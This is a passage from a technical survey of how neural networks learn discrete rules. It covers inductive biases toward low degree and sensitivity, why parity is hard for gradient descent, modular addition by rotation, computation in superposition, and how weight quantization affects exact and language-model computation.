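György and colleagues prove a general version: for any threshold function of d bits, there is a set of at most 2d + 2 examples for which the maximum-margin classifier is correct on every input. Comparing two 20-bit numbers takes 40 input bits, so 82 well-chosen examples are enough, while half a million random ones may not be. The proof starts from the maximum-margin classifier for the complete set of inputs. Its weight vector is a positive combination of differences between examples of opposite classes closest to the boundary. By Carathéodory's theorem, d + 1 of these differences are enough, and they involve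 at most 2d + 2 examples.

The training examples have to be chosen carefully. There are exponentially many examples next to the boundary, and when György and colleagues drew training examples at random from these, the number needed to learn the rule exactly still grew exponentially with m.

The result also doesn't carry over to larger networks, because a teaching set depends on the learner as well as the rule. György and colleagues expect that a multilayer network trained on the same small set would do very poorly. More powerful learners need larger teaching sets, which may be infeasible to compute.

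### Which of the matching functions does training find?

Without a teaching set, many functions fit the training data, and gradient descent picks one of them. In *Generalization on the Unseen, Logic Reasoning and Degree Curriculum*, Abbe, Bengio and colleagues (2023) studied which one it picks by excluding part of the input space from training and checking what networks output there.

Their answer uses a standard way of writing Boolean functions. With bits written as +1 and −1, every function is a sum of products of distinct bits, each with its own coefficient, and there is only one way to write it. The degree of the function is the number of bits in its longest product. For instance, the majority vote of three voters is

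Maj = (x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − x₁x₂x₃)/2

which has degree 3. Suppose voters 1 and 2 never both vote −1 in the training data, so training covers six of the eight possible votes. On those six, at least one of x₁ and x₂ is +1, so (1 − x₁)(1 − x₂) is zero. One can add any multiple of it to the majority function without changing a single training answer. Adding x₃/2 times this expression cancels the triple product and leaves

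(x₁ + x₂ + 2x₃ − x₁x₃ − x₂x₃)/2

This function has degree 2, and Abbe and colleagues predict that a network will learn it. It agrees with the majority on all six votes in the training data. When voters 1 and 2 both vote −1, it reduces to 2x₃ − 1. If voter 3 then votes +1, the function outputs +1, although the majority voted −1. If voter 3 votes −1, it outputs −3, which has the right sign but isn't a possible result of a vote.

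Abbe and colleagues proved this preference for low degree in simple models. One is the random features model, a network with one hidden layer that has random, fixed hidden weights and trained output weights. With d inputs, a product of k bits contributes to each hidden unit with a strength of about d^(−k/2), so the squared output weights must sum to about d^k to reproduce it. Gradient descent from zero finds the function that fits the data with the smallest such sum, so it uses long products only where shorter ones cannot fit the data. The theorem holds in the limit of many inputs and hidden units, for rules that depend on only a few inputs. They also proved a version for two types of linear network, where one input never changes during training.

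For transformers, the evidence is experimental. In one experiment with 15 input bits, the rule was the product x₀x₁, which is +1 when the two bits are equal, and training left out every input in which both were −1. The transformer learned a function very close to x₀ + x₁ − 1, whose sign is AND, as in Elser and Lal's networks. It fitted the training data and would have had perfect accuracy on any test that also left out the inputs with two −1s.

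The preference can be weak or absent. Fully connected networks with several trained layers had a weaker preference, and the function they learned kept part of the longer product. High learning rates weakened the preference further. When the rule was a product of four bits and the input contained no other bits, a transformer trained with one of the bits held fixed still came close to the true function. A transformer that processes its input from left to right, without separate information about positions, showed the preference only for some placements of the relevant bits. *On the Minimal Degree Bias in Generalization on the Unseen* (2024) shows that for inputs that aren't Boolean, even the random features model can lose the preference, unless the random features are small.

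Abbe and colleagues call a preference for low degree a form of Occam's razor, but doubt that it is the right one for reasoning tasks. They think a preference for short descriptions might work better, which is also the idea behind MDL training.

### Functions that react to every bit

Degree is closely tied to sensitivity. The sensitivity of a Boolean function at an input is the number of bits that would change the answer if flipped, and its average sensitivity is the mean over all inputs. The function that copies its first bit has an average sensitivity of 1. The average sensitivity of the majority function on n bits grows like √n. Parity, which is determined by whether the number of 1s is even or odd, has an average sensitivity of n, the maximum, because flipping any bit changes the answer.

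In the voting example, the majority function has an average sensitivity of 1.5, and the low-degree substitute, once rounded to ±1, has 1.25. But the two measures don't always agree. Hahn and Rofin's version of average sensitivity, which also covers non-Boolean functions, gives the unrounded substitute 2.5 because of its output of −3.

In *Simplicity Bias in Transformers and their Ability to Learn Sparse Boolean Functions*, Bhattamishra, Patel and colleagues (2022) trained transformers and LSTMs on 1,000 random 40-bit strings with random labels until the networks fitted every label. There was no rule to find, so any regularity in the learned functions had to come from the networks and the training. Both kinds of network started with functions of low sensitivity, which increased during training, but the transformers ended up with much lower sensitivity than the LSTMs.

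A preference for low sensitivity often helps, and it produces a wrong rule only when the right one is sensitive. Bhattamishra and colleagues also trained transformers and LSTMs on rules that depend on only a few bits, with 10% of the labels wrong. The transformers generalized almost perfectly, while the LSTMs fitted the wrong labels and did poorly on new strings.

Hahn and Rofin (2024), in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*, trace the preference to the architecture. An attention head averages over positions, so flipping one of n bits changes the average by only about 1/n. To change its answer, a transformer has to amplify that difference. Layer normalization, which rescales the signals at each position to a standard size, can do this by dividing by a very small number. But then a slight change in the weights changes that number and therefore the answer.

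They proved that this is unavoidable when inputs are long enough. If a transformer computes parity, a random change to its weights, however small, eventually produces an average squared error of nearly 1 or more as inputs get longer. A network that always outputs 0 has an error of at most 1. The weights that compute parity are therefore isolated points that gradient descent is unlikely to find. According to *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (2025), this explains why practical transformers have repeatedly failed to learn parity on long inputs, even though some transformers can represent it.

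Hahn and Rofin trained transformers on random functions of 10 bits, using 128, 256 or 512 of the 1,024 possible inputs. The networks learned functions that were less sensitive than the originals, and sensitivity was lower when they trained on fewer examples. The theorem covers the limit of long inputs and the shape of the loss, not the path that training takes. Transformers can learn short parities, and 39 of Hahn and Rofin's training runs on 25-bit parity succeeded.

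### Why parity gives gradient descent so little to go on

Parity is also hard for networks without attention, but for a different reason. In the usual version, the answer is the product of k bits out of n, and the learner isn't told which k.

With squared-error loss, the labels y affect the gradient for a weight only through the average of y·g(x), where g(x) is the rate at which the output changes with that weight. When y is a product of bits, this average is the coefficient of that product in g. The squares of g's coefficients add up to the average of g², which we can take to be at most 1. If there are M possible sets of k bits, their squared coefficients average at most 1/M, so a typical coefficient is at most about 1/√M.

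For 5 bits out of 128, M is about 265 million and the typical signal is at most 1/16,000. An average over N random examples has noise of about 1/√N, so the signal stays below the noise until N reaches hundreds of millions. For 4 bits out of 40, M is 91,390, and around 100,000 examples are enough. Bhattamishra and colleagues found that transformers did learn parities of that size.

Malach and Shalev-Shwartz (2019), in *Learning Boolean Circuits with Neural Networks*, trained a network with one hidden layer to compute the parity of 5 bits out of 128. Training failed completely when each bit was 1 with probability 0.5, but the network reached perfect accuracy when they raised the probability to 0.6. The rule was the same, but the change gave each relevant bit a small correlation with the answer. With bits written as ±1, that correlation is 0.2⁴ = 0.0016, compared with 0.00006 for an irrelevant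 bit. Both correlations are zero when the probability is 0.5.

The order of the examples can also supply the missing signal. Abbe and colleagues trained a fully connected network on the parity of all 30 bits of its input, and it failed to learn the rule with up to 100,000 examples. The same network succeeded when it trained first on inputs with at most one −1, then at most two, and so on.

None of this is due to a lack of information in the data. Two different parities disagree on half of all inputs, so the disagreement bound does not prevent random examples from distinguishing them. Each example gives a linear equation modulo 2 about which bits matter. Solving these equations by Gaussian elimination identifies the right bits out of 128 from about 140 random examples.

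Gradient descent can learn parities in principle. Abbe and Sandon (2020), in *On the universality of deep learning*, proved that a specially built network can learn them efficiently by stochastic gradient descent with one example per step, even with some noise in the gradients. The starting weights, which are the same for every target parity, make the training steps carry out another learning algorithm, such as Gaussian elimination. The result breaks down if each step averages over many examples at limited precision, because averaging removes the information that single examples carry. Abbe and Sandon see no practical reason to train networks this way, but their theorem means that parity is hard only for particular ways of using gradient descent.

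### A single fixed rule that gradient descent can't learn

Hardness results for parity usually concern a family of rules, one for each set of bits. Pozdnyakov (2026), in *On (Not) Learning the Möbius Function*, proves a similar result for one fixed rule from number theory. The Möbius function μ(n) is 0 if a square greater than 1 divides n. Otherwise it is +1 if n has an even number of prime factors and −1 if the number is odd. For example, μ(6) = 1, μ(30) = −1 and μ(12) = 0.

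The network receives n either as its digits in a fixed prime base or as its remainders after division by many primes. It can be any fully connected network with random starting weights, and it is trained by gradient descent with some added noise. The number of steps and the precision of the gradients can grow with the number of inputs d, but no faster than some power of d. As d increases, the probability that the trained network does noticeably better than always answering 0 goes to zero.

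The proof relies on symmetry, like György and colleagues' argument about "at least" and "greater than". A network with random starting weights is no better suited to the Möbius function μ than to any of a large set of transformed versions of it, so learning one is as hard as learning them all. The remaining step is to show that μ has almost no correlation with any parity of the binary digits, or with the corresponding functions in other bases. Mathematicians had already proved this for binary digits, and Pozdnyakov extends the result to all prime bases.

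So gradient descent can fail even on a fixed rule with no hidden choice of bits. The theorem doesn't cover transformers with learned encodings trained by ordinary stochastic gradient descent. Pozdnyakov expects them to fail too, and cites experiments in which transformers predicted better than chance whether μ(n) is zero but struggled to predict its sign.

Poor test accuracy reveals this kind of failure. A failure is harder to notice when the rule is easy to learn on most inputs but involves something like parity on a few, because the network can then score close to 100% without learning the hard part.

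### Near-perfect on one distribution, near chance on another

The clearest evidence of a hidden wrong rule comes from the SimpleLogic task. In 2022, Zhang and colleagues, who also set BERT's weights by hand to solve the task, trained BERT on it in the ordinary way. They generated problems by two methods. One picked facts and rules at random and then worked out which statements followed, while the other first decided which statements were true and then picked facts and rules to match. Both methods can produce problems from the whole space, with similar proportions of yes and no answers. György and colleagues report that BERT became nearly perfect on new problems from the method it was trained on but dropped to about chance on problems from the other.

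One possible shortcut is to count the rules. An extra rule can never make a provable statement unprovable, so in problems made from random facts and rules, a longer list of rules makes the answer "yes" more likely. A network can use such clues without making any deductions, but the clues become unreliable when the problems come from another source.

György and colleagues repeated the task in 2025 with a newer transformer that wrote out its deductions step by step. They trained it only on problems of the first type. It then solved every test problem of that type and 99.9% of the other type. The gap between the two types had almost closed, but the model still scored perfectly on the first type with a rule that wasn't exact.

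They also cite 2023 experiments by Liu and colleagues in which transformers learned to imitate finite automata. Those networks were also almost perfect on inputs like those in training and unreliable on others.

A made-up case shows how that can happen even when string length stays the same. A two-state automaton can compute the parity of a 40-bit string. Suppose a network computes it correctly when the string contains between 10 and 30 ones, and guesses otherwise. Of all random strings, 99.93% fall in that range, so about half of all random 1,000-string tests would contain only strings the network gets right. If each bit is instead a 1 with probability 0.9, then 99.5% of strings have more than 30 ones, and the network guesses on all of those.

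All of these are small networks trained on a single task, and they don't show whether current language models still fail the same way.

### Failures that no learner could avoid

György and colleagues point out that some shortcuts come from gaps in the training data rather than from the learner. If the data contain no equal pairs, "at least" and "greater than" fit them equally well, and a different algorithm could guess better only by luck or through a built-in preference. Similarly, in the voting example, a learner that always completed the table with the majority vote would be right about this election but wrong about one in which voter 3 did have the casting vote.

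With parity, by contrast, the data determine the rule, and Gaussian elimination finds it but ordinary training doesn't. We can fairly attribute that failure to gradient descent, at least as people normally use it.

With SimpleLogic, it is harder to tell how much of BERT's failure came from the data and how much from the way it learned. Any problem in the space could appear in training, and some setting of the weights solves the task exactly. A learner that searched through short programs might well have found step-by-step deduction, which takes only a few lines of code. But BERT was nearly perfect on its training distribution, so its shortcut can have failed on only a small share of the training problems. Nobody has worked out how many examples it would take to rule that shortcut out.

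## What do trained networks compute in place of the rule?

Small networks trained on discrete tasks often calculate with angles, or with averages over many noisy units, and pick the right answer because it gets the highest score. This can't be seen from test accuracy, so researchers look for patterns in a trained network's weights, work out what calculation those patterns could carry out, and check by altering the network.

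### Adding by rotating

The best-studied case is modular addition. The sum of a and b modulo p is the remainder after dividing a + b by p, so 6 + 3 modulo 7 is 2. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer on 30% of all pairs of numbers modulo 113. At first it only memorized those pairs, but after about 10,000 passes through the data it also got nearly all the other pairs right.

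The network places each number on a circle. For a whole number k, called the frequency, the number a becomes the angle wa, where w = 2πk/p, and the first layer stores the cosine and sine of that angle. The next layers combine the two numbers using the identity

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

and the matching one for the sine. Adding two numbers has become adding two angles, and full turns drop out, just as multiples of p should. Finally, each possible answer c gets the score

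cos(w(a + b − c))

which is 1 for the right answer and, when p is prime, lower for all others.

Take 6 + 3 modulo 7. With k = 1, each number is one-seventh of a turn, about 51.4°. The 6 becomes 308.6° and the 3 becomes 154.3°. Together they make 462.9°, which points the same way as 102.9°, the angle for 2. The right answer scores 1, but its neighbours 1 and 3 score 0.62. A second wave with k = 2 also peaks at 2, but it drops faster on either side:

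| Possible answer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score with k = 1 | −0.22 | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 |
| Score with k = 2 | −0.90 | −0.22 | 1.00 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Sum | −1.12 | 0.40 | 2.00 | 0.40 | −1.12 | −0.28 | −0.28 |

The right answer's lead over the runner-up grows from 0.38 to 1.60 because the waves peak together only at the right answer. Adding the wave with k = 3 brings every wrong answer's score to −0.5 and the right answer's score to 3.

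When the modulus is large, a single wave barely separates the right answer from the closest wrong ones. Modulo 113, the best wrong answer scores only 0.0015 less than the right one. The network that Nanda and colleagues analyzed uses five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If the five waves were equally strong, the right answer would score 5 and the best wrong answer 2.59. Every score could then be off by up to 1.2 without changing which answer scores highest.

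The network's scores are slightly inaccurate. For frequency 14, the two products in the identity should have equal coefficients, but the network's are 44.6 and 43.6. A sum of five ideal waves accounts for 95% of the variance in its scores. When Nanda and colleagues replaced the scores with that sum, the test loss fell from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 4.7 × 10⁻⁸. Removing the five frequencies from the network reduced it to guessing, and removing all the others slightly improved it.

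A trained network can give exact answers even though none of its signals are two-valued. In *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a network with one hidden layer to add modulo 23, using all 529 pairs of inputs, and it got every pair right.

Weight penalties help here, although they pulled the counting LSTM away from its exact solution. In the experiments by Nanda and colleagues, the network never did more than memorize without a penalty, and weight decay later removed what remained of the memorized pairs. The penalties probably affect the two networks differently because exact counting needed a few enormous weights, whereas rotation uses many moderate ones.

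### Noisy units and false peaks

The identity requires products, but units add their inputs. Squaring a sum is one way to get a product, because (cos wa + cos wb)² contains the term 2cos(wa)cos(wb). These networks use the ReLU, which outputs its input if that is positive and 0 otherwise. The ReLU equals (x + |x|)/2, and |x| is symmetric around zero like x². He and colleagues swapped the activation function after training to test whether the network relies on this symmetric part. The network still answered every pair correctly with |x| or x², but got about 4% right with x or x³, which have no symmetric part.

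Each unit contributes a wave that peaks at the right answer, but squaring also produces unwanted terms that add noise to it. The noise depends on the unit's phase, which is where its wave starts. In a wide network, the phases spread evenly around the circle, so most of the noise cancels when the output layer adds the contributions together.

But part of the error remains. He and colleagues calculated the total output exactly for idealized squaring units with evenly spread phases and all frequencies present. It has a true peak at a + b and false peaks at 2a and 2b, each half as high above the baseline. For 6 + 3 modulo 7, the right answer, 2, scores 2.5 on a suitable scale. The false peaks at 5 (2 × 6 modulo 7) and 6 (2 × 3) score 0.75, and all other answers score −1. Adding more units of the same kind doesn't remove the false peaks, and checking only the highest-scoring answer doesn't reveal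 them.

### Replacing learned weights with ideal waves

If a network holds a noisy version of an algorithm, cleaning up its weights should improve its answers. Swaroop (2026) tried this in *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking*, using networks with 256 hidden ReLU units trained on 30% of the pairs modulo 97. In one set of experiments, 30% of the training labels were deliberately wrong, and the networks got 0.40% of the pairs left out of training right, worse than guessing.

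For each hidden unit, Swaroop extracted the dominant frequency of its weights and the phases of its three waves, one for each input number and one for the output. He then built a new network with the same frequencies and phases but perfectly regular waves of equal height. He used cosines for the output weights and square waves, which jump between +1 and −1, for the input weights, because the trained input weights already had nearly that shape. This network got 95.8% of the remaining pairs right. Swaroop also took networks trained on correct labels and stopped them just after they had memorized their training pairs. These networks scored 0% on the remaining pairs, but the versions he rebuilt in the same way scored 85.2%.

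So the weights of a network that can't add may already contain most of what it needs to add. The waves peak together at the right answer only if each unit's output phase equals the sum of its two input phases. This held almost exactly for the units with clear waves, even in the noisy networks. The clean-up doesn't impose that relation, since applying it to random weights gives about 1 in 97 right, the same as guessing. Swaroop concludes that the late jump in accuracy comes from sharpening an algorithm that is already there.

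But the clean-up adds a lot. It restricts each unit's weights to a single frequency, gives all the waves the same amplitude and discards everything else, which requires knowing the algorithm beforehand. The 95.8% figure is for the rebuilt network, and the trained network still got more than 99% of new pairs wrong.

The rebuilt network isn't exact either, as it fails on about one pair in 24. For networks that had fully learned to add, the clean-up lowered accuracy from 99.98% to 99.92%. Swaroop proves that ideal waves with random phases give perfect accuracy in the limit of infinitely many units, but networks built this way from scratch with 256 units reach 98.5%. The method failed on networks with tanh activations, where accuracy was 0.8%. All of these networks have a single hidden layer and learned only modular addition.

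### Many ANDs from few units

Averaging over noisy units also lets a network compute more functions than it has units. Suppose a network has to output the AND of each of the 4,950 pairs of 100 inputs. A ReLU unit with weights of 1 and a bias of −1 computes one AND exactly, so 4,950 hidden units are enough. If only a few inputs are 1 at the same time, far fewer hidden units are enough.

*Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) describes a network that approximates the AND of pairs of inputs. Each hidden unit is connected to a small random subset of the inputs, with weights of 1 and a bias of −1, so it is active only when at least two inputs in its subset are 1. The output layer computes the AND of two inputs by averaging all the units connected to both. If both inputs are 1, all of those units are active. Otherwise a unit is active only if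 other inputs in its subset happen to be 1, which is rare, so the average stays close to 0.

If at most a fixed number of inputs can be 1 at once, the number of units needed for a given accuracy grows only as a power of the logarithm of the number of inputs. Halving the permitted error takes roughly four times as many units. Computing in this shared way is called computation in superposition. The name comes from superposition, which means storing more features in a layer than it has dimensions.

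Its outputs are only close to 0 and 1, so errors would build up in a circuit with many layers, as they do in the chain of AND gates. Hänni and colleagues prevent this by adding layers that correct the errors.

Newgas (2025) trained networks on this task in *Compressed Computation*, typically with 1,000 hidden units and 100 inputs, exactly three of which were 1 at a time. The weights into each unit took one of two values, with no visible pattern in which inputs got which value. In a representative case, about three-quarters of the weights were 0.1 and the rest were −0.25. No weight was near zero, so every unit depended on every input. Every unit also contributed to every output.

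For any two inputs, the hidden units then fall into four groups. With a bias of 0.05 and all other inputs at 0, they output:

| Inputs | Weights 0.1 and 0.1 | Weights 0.1 and −0.25 | Weights −0.25 and 0.1 | Weights −0.25 and −0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 0, 1 | 0.15 | 0 | 0.15 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 1 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Adding the outer two columns, subtracting the inner two and multiplying by 4 gives 0, 0, 0 and 1, which is AND. Other combinations of the same columns give XOR or any other function of the two inputs.

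The other 98 inputs disturb these values, and the output layer reduces the disturbance by averaging over the units in each group. Newgas estimates, using several approximations, that the typical error is proportional to s/√d, where s is the number of inputs that are 1 and d is the number of hidden units. Going from 1,000 units to 4,000 would therefore halve the error. Training produced the dense circuit even with 4,950 units, which is enough for each AND to have its own unit and for the network to make no errors. Newgas points out that weight decay favours spreading a calculation over many small weights.

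When ten or more inputs were 1 at a time, some networks output roughly 0.4 times the sum of the two inputs instead of their AND. This gives 0.4 when one input is 1 and 0.8 when both are, so rounding would still give the right answer if the values were accurate.

### Criticism of the toy models

Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, criticize a related toy model by Braun and colleagues, in which 50 hidden units seemed to compute the ReLU of each of 100 inputs. They traced its surprisingly low loss to an accidental feature of the setup that mixed other inputs into the training targets. Without the mixing, the network did no better on sparse inputs than one that computes 50 of the functions perfectly and ignores the other 50. The targets in Newgas's task are plain ANDs, so this criticism doesn't apply to it.

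Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Compressed Computation under L⁴ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, then trained a version without the mixing, using the fourth power of the error instead of the square, which penalizes large errors more heavily. That network computed all 100 functions about equally well. Each input strongly activated only five to seven of the 50 units, which is closer to the sparse construction by Hänni and colleagues than to Newgas's dense circuit. The kind of circuit that training produces evidently depends on the task and the loss.

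A more general objection is that a low average error doesn't show that a network gets every output right. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *The Ball and the Box*, analyze a hand-built layer that computes the AND of every pair among about a trillion inputs, 1,024 of which are 1. The expected share of wrong outputs is 7.1 × 10⁻²², but the layer has about 6 × 10²³ outputs, and at least one was wrong in 85% of simulated trials. Li and colleagues ask anyone who claims that a learned layer computes in superposition, including in the AND task, to say whether they mean that its average error is low or that all its outputs are right at once. Newgas reports an average loss, so we can't tell how often his networks get all 4,950 answers right on the same input.

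### When smooth units are cheaper

A continuous solution can be smaller than a discrete one. DasGupta and Schnitger (1996) proved this in *Analog Versus Discrete Neural Networks* for a certain family of Boolean functions of n bits. Two gates with a sufficiently smooth activation function can compute these functions, while the number of threshold gates needed grows at least in proportion to log n.

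Parity illustrates how this can happen. A smooth gate can pass on a quantity, whereas a threshold gate passes on only a single bit. A single unit with a cosine activation function and a weight of π on every input outputs cos(π × the number of 1s). This is +1 when the number of 1s is even and −1 when it is odd, so the unit computes the parity of any number of bits.

The cosine unit saves gates, but its weights must be precise. If the weights are 0.1% too large and the input is a thousand 1s, the unit outputs the cosine of 1,001π instead of 1,000π and gives the opposite answer. A larger circuit of threshold gates with comfortable margins would tolerate an error of that size.

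### How language models add

Large language models also use angles to add. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found that three mid-sized models represent numbers on a generalized helix, a curve that circles around as it moves forward. To add two numbers, the models combine the two helices into a helix for the sum and read the answer from it. Kantamneni and Tegmark tested this account by intervening on the models' internal values, and found that the helix was strongly involved in addition and subtraction.

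According to *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026), Feucht and colleagues found that the language model Llama-3.1-8B adds with circles of periods 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, which suit decimal numbers. It uses the same circles for months, weekdays and hours of the day, although one might expect a 12-step circle for months and a 7-step circle for weekdays.

Adding 47 and 28 with just two of the periods shows why several are useful to a model. On the circle with period 100, each unit is 3.6°, so the angles are 169.2° and 100.8°, and their sum of 270° represents 75. On the circle with period 10, each unit is 36°, so the angles are 252° and 288°, and their sum is 180° after removing a full turn, which represents a last digit of 5. If both results are off by 9°, the period-100 circle gives 72.5 or 77.5, which is only the approximate size of the sum. The period-10 circle is off by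 a quarter of a digit, so its result is still closest to 5. The only number near 72.5 or 77.5 that ends in 5 is 75, so the two imprecise angles together give the exact sum.

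## What happens when the weights are rounded?

Rounding a unit's weights cannot change its answers if the resulting errors add up to less than its margin. Language models perform almost as well with 8-bit weights, and usually only a little worse with 4-bit weights. At 3 bits, many get much worse, especially at multi-step calculation. But an exact solution can also fail under rounding, so this failure doesn't prove that a network had learned only an approximation.

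### When rounding is safe

Uniform quantization rounds each weight to the nearest of a set of evenly spaced values. With b bits there are 2^b values, so the step between neighbors is the range of the weights divided by 2^b − 1 (Li, Su and colleagues, 2025, *Quantization Meets Reasoning*). A symmetric version centers the values on zero and leaves one of them unused. With 4 bits, each rounded weight is ks, where k is a whole number from −7 to 7 and s is one-seventh of the largest absolute weight. The rounding error is at most s/2.

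Suppose a unit has m inputs between −1 and 1, and rounding changes each weight by at most e. If dᵢ is the change in the i-th weight, the weighted sum changes by

|d₁x₁ + … + dₘxₘ| ≤ |d₁| + … + |dₘ| ≤ m·e

Before rounding, the sum differs from the threshold by at least the margin on every relevant input. If m·e is below the margin, the sum stays on the same side of the threshold and no answer changes. Rounding the bias too adds one more error term, as if the unit had another input that is always 1.

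The AND gate with two weights of w has a margin of w/2, so it still works if rounding changes each weight by less than w/4. The unit that compares two 8-bit numbers has 16 inputs and a margin of 1/2, so each weight must change by less than 1/32. Its largest weight is 128, which is 4,096 times that limit, so a symmetric grid that is fine enough needs 13 bits per weight. These limits assume the worst case, where all the errors push the sum in the same direction. Direct calculation shows that 9 bits are enough for the comparison unit if its threshold isn't rounded.

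### Comparing two 8-bit numbers with 4-bit weights

With 4-bit weights, the step is 128/7, or about 18.3. LEFT's weights then become:

| Weight | 128 | 64 | 32 | 16 | 8 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In steps | 7.00 | 3.50 | 1.75 | 0.88 | 0.44 | 0.22 | 0.11 | 0.05 |
| Rounded | 7 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

RIGHT's weights are the negatives of LEFT's. The rounded unit ignores the last four bits of both numbers. If the first four bits agree, its weighted sum is zero and it always outputs that LEFT is at least RIGHT. This output is wrong whenever LEFT's last four bits form the smaller number, as they do in 120 of 256 combinations (47%).

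The unit makes a second kind of mistake because the first bit is now worth 7 steps instead of 8. A number that begins with 0111 gets 4 + 2 + 1 = 7 steps, the same as one that begins with 1000. If LEFT begins with 0111 and RIGHT with 1000, the unit treats them as equal and gives the wrong answer.

Two random numbers agree in their first four bits with probability 1/16, and the second case has probability 1/256. The share of wrong answers is

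1/16 × 15/32 + 1/256 = 17/512

or 3.3%. (The weight 64 is exactly halfway between 3 and 4 steps. Rounding it down to 3 would make the share 19/512.) On pairs in which RIGHT is larger by one, the unit is wrong in 241 of 255 cases. Before rounding, it was right on every pair.

The damage from 4-bit rounding depends on which values the grid contains. *Quantization Hurts Reasoning?* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) calculates a separate step for every 128 consecutive weights, so that one large weight doesn't make the grid coarse for all the others. In the comparison unit, using one step for the weights from 128 to 16 and another for those from 8 to 1 reduces the share of wrong answers to 17/4,096, or 0.4%. A grid of powers of two removes all the errors, because one sign bit and three exponent bits can represent exactly the unit's sixteen weights, ±1, ±2, ±4 and so on up to ±128.

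Rounding the weights to a uniform 8-bit grid still causes one error among the 65,536 input pairs. The largest weight becomes 127 steps, so the unit no longer distinguishes 127 from 128 and wrongly outputs that 127 is at least 128. A test on randomly chosen pairs would almost certainly miss this error, and the rounding would appear lossless.

### Smaller weights, more units

A network doesn't need large weights to compare numbers if it has more units. Split each 8-bit number into four pairs of bits. For each pair, one unit can check whether LEFT's part is greater than RIGHT's and another whether it is at least as great, using only the weights ±2 and ±1. To combine a higher part with a lower one, a further unit checks whether

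2 × (higher part greater) + (higher part at least as great) + (lower part at least as great) ≥ 2

Replacing the last term with "lower part greater" gives the strict comparison. Eleven step units in three layers can do the whole task, with no weight larger than 2. All eleven still give the right answers when their weights are rounded to 4 or even 3 bits.

*On the Complexity of Neural Network Representations* (Kılıç, 2024) studies this trade-off between weight size and circuit size for circuits that compute the function exactly. A single unit can need weights that grow exponentially with the number of inputs to compute a linear threshold function, but two layers can compute any such function with weights and a number of units that grow only polynomially. For example, five units with weights of 1 and −1 can check whether two 8-bit numbers are equal, if each unit tests whether its weighted sum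 equals a given value. A single unit of this kind can do the same check by using the place values as weights, but these go up to 128.

Low precision can do much more harm than this in other models of computation. One model stores labelled points and answers with the label of the point nearest to the input. Kılıç cites a result by Hajnal, Liu and Turán that this method can compute the parity of n bits with n + 1 points if their coordinates have about log₂ n bits of precision. With one-bit coordinates, it needs 2ⁿ points. For 20 bits, that is 1,048,576 points instead of 21.

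Rounding changes a trained network's weights but not its architecture. If the network relied on a few precise weights, it has no extra units to compensate for the rounding errors.

### How rounding errors pass through layers

Each layer of a rounded network adds its own errors and passes on those of earlier layers. *Quantization Degradation in Large Language Models* (Zhou, Cao and colleagues, 2026) measures both effects by comparing the internal values of language models with and without rounded weights. It divides the energy of the original signal (the sum of its squared values) by the energy of the error.

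In the comparison unit with 4-bit weights, this ratio is 112 for random pairs of numbers. For pairs that agree in their first four bits, it is 1, because the rounded sum is always zero and the error is as large as the signal. The weights and their errors are the same in both cases, so the difference comes from the inputs. Zhou and colleagues found a similar effect in language models, where the same rounded weights gave a lower ratio on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems, than on ordinary text or commonsense questions. This was mainly because the internal values on GSM8K lined up more closely with the weight errors.

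To follow errors from layer to layer, they turn the ratio upside down. If R is the error energy relative to the signal when it enters a layer, then approximately

R after the layer = G × R + Q

where Q is the error that the layer adds and G is how much it amplifies the error it receives. Suppose Q is 0.01 in each of 36 layers. With G = 0.9, the error levels off at about a tenth of the signal. With G = 1 it reaches 0.36, and with G = 1.1 it ends up about three times as large as the signal. In the chain of AND gates, the strong gate has a G close to zero because it is saturated, while the weak gate amplifies errors from the second gate on.

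In most layers of the language models, the errors passed on from earlier layers were larger than those the layer added. The middle layers of small models amplified errors, whereas those of larger models mostly passed them on unchanged or reduced them slightly. Larger models also added less error per layer. The analysis compares each rounded model with its original, so it can't show whether the original was following a rule.

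### Language models at 8, 4, 3 and 2 bits

Zhou and colleagues tested ten open language models on eleven benchmarks and measured what percentage of each model's accuracy above guessing remained after rounding. The table gives this percentage for the Qwen3 models, which are named by their number of weights in billions. The rounding method was GPTQ, which rounds the weights block by block and adjusts those not yet rounded to compensate for the error.

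| Model | 8 bits | 4 bits | 3 bits | 2 bits | Commonsense only, 3 bits | Reasoning only, 3 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 100.7 | 70.8 | 30.6 | 6.3 | 55.3 | 20.9 |
| 1.7B | 100.8 | 80.7 | 44.2 | 3.6 | 70.2 | 23.5 |
| 4B | 100.1 | 95.4 | 72.4 | 2.5 | 85.2 | 65.7 |
| 8B | 100.2 | 95.9 | 81.2 | 2.2 | 89.5 | 76.5 |
| 14B | 100.1 | 98.1 | 87.9 | 8.4 | 93.7 | 86.4 |

The reasoning benchmarks include GSM8K and another set of math problems, but also science and general-knowledge questions that take several steps.

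The rounding method matters as much as the size of the model. Going from 4 bits to 3 lowered performance by a median of 43.7 percentage points with plain rounding to the nearest value and 12.7 with GPTQ. The drop was 10.8 points with AWQ, which first rescales the weights according to the typical size of their inputs, and 5.9 with SPQR. At 3 bits, Qwen3-8B kept 23% of its reasoning performance with plain rounding and 88% with SPQR, so most of the loss from plain rounding at this precision comes from how it picks the values.

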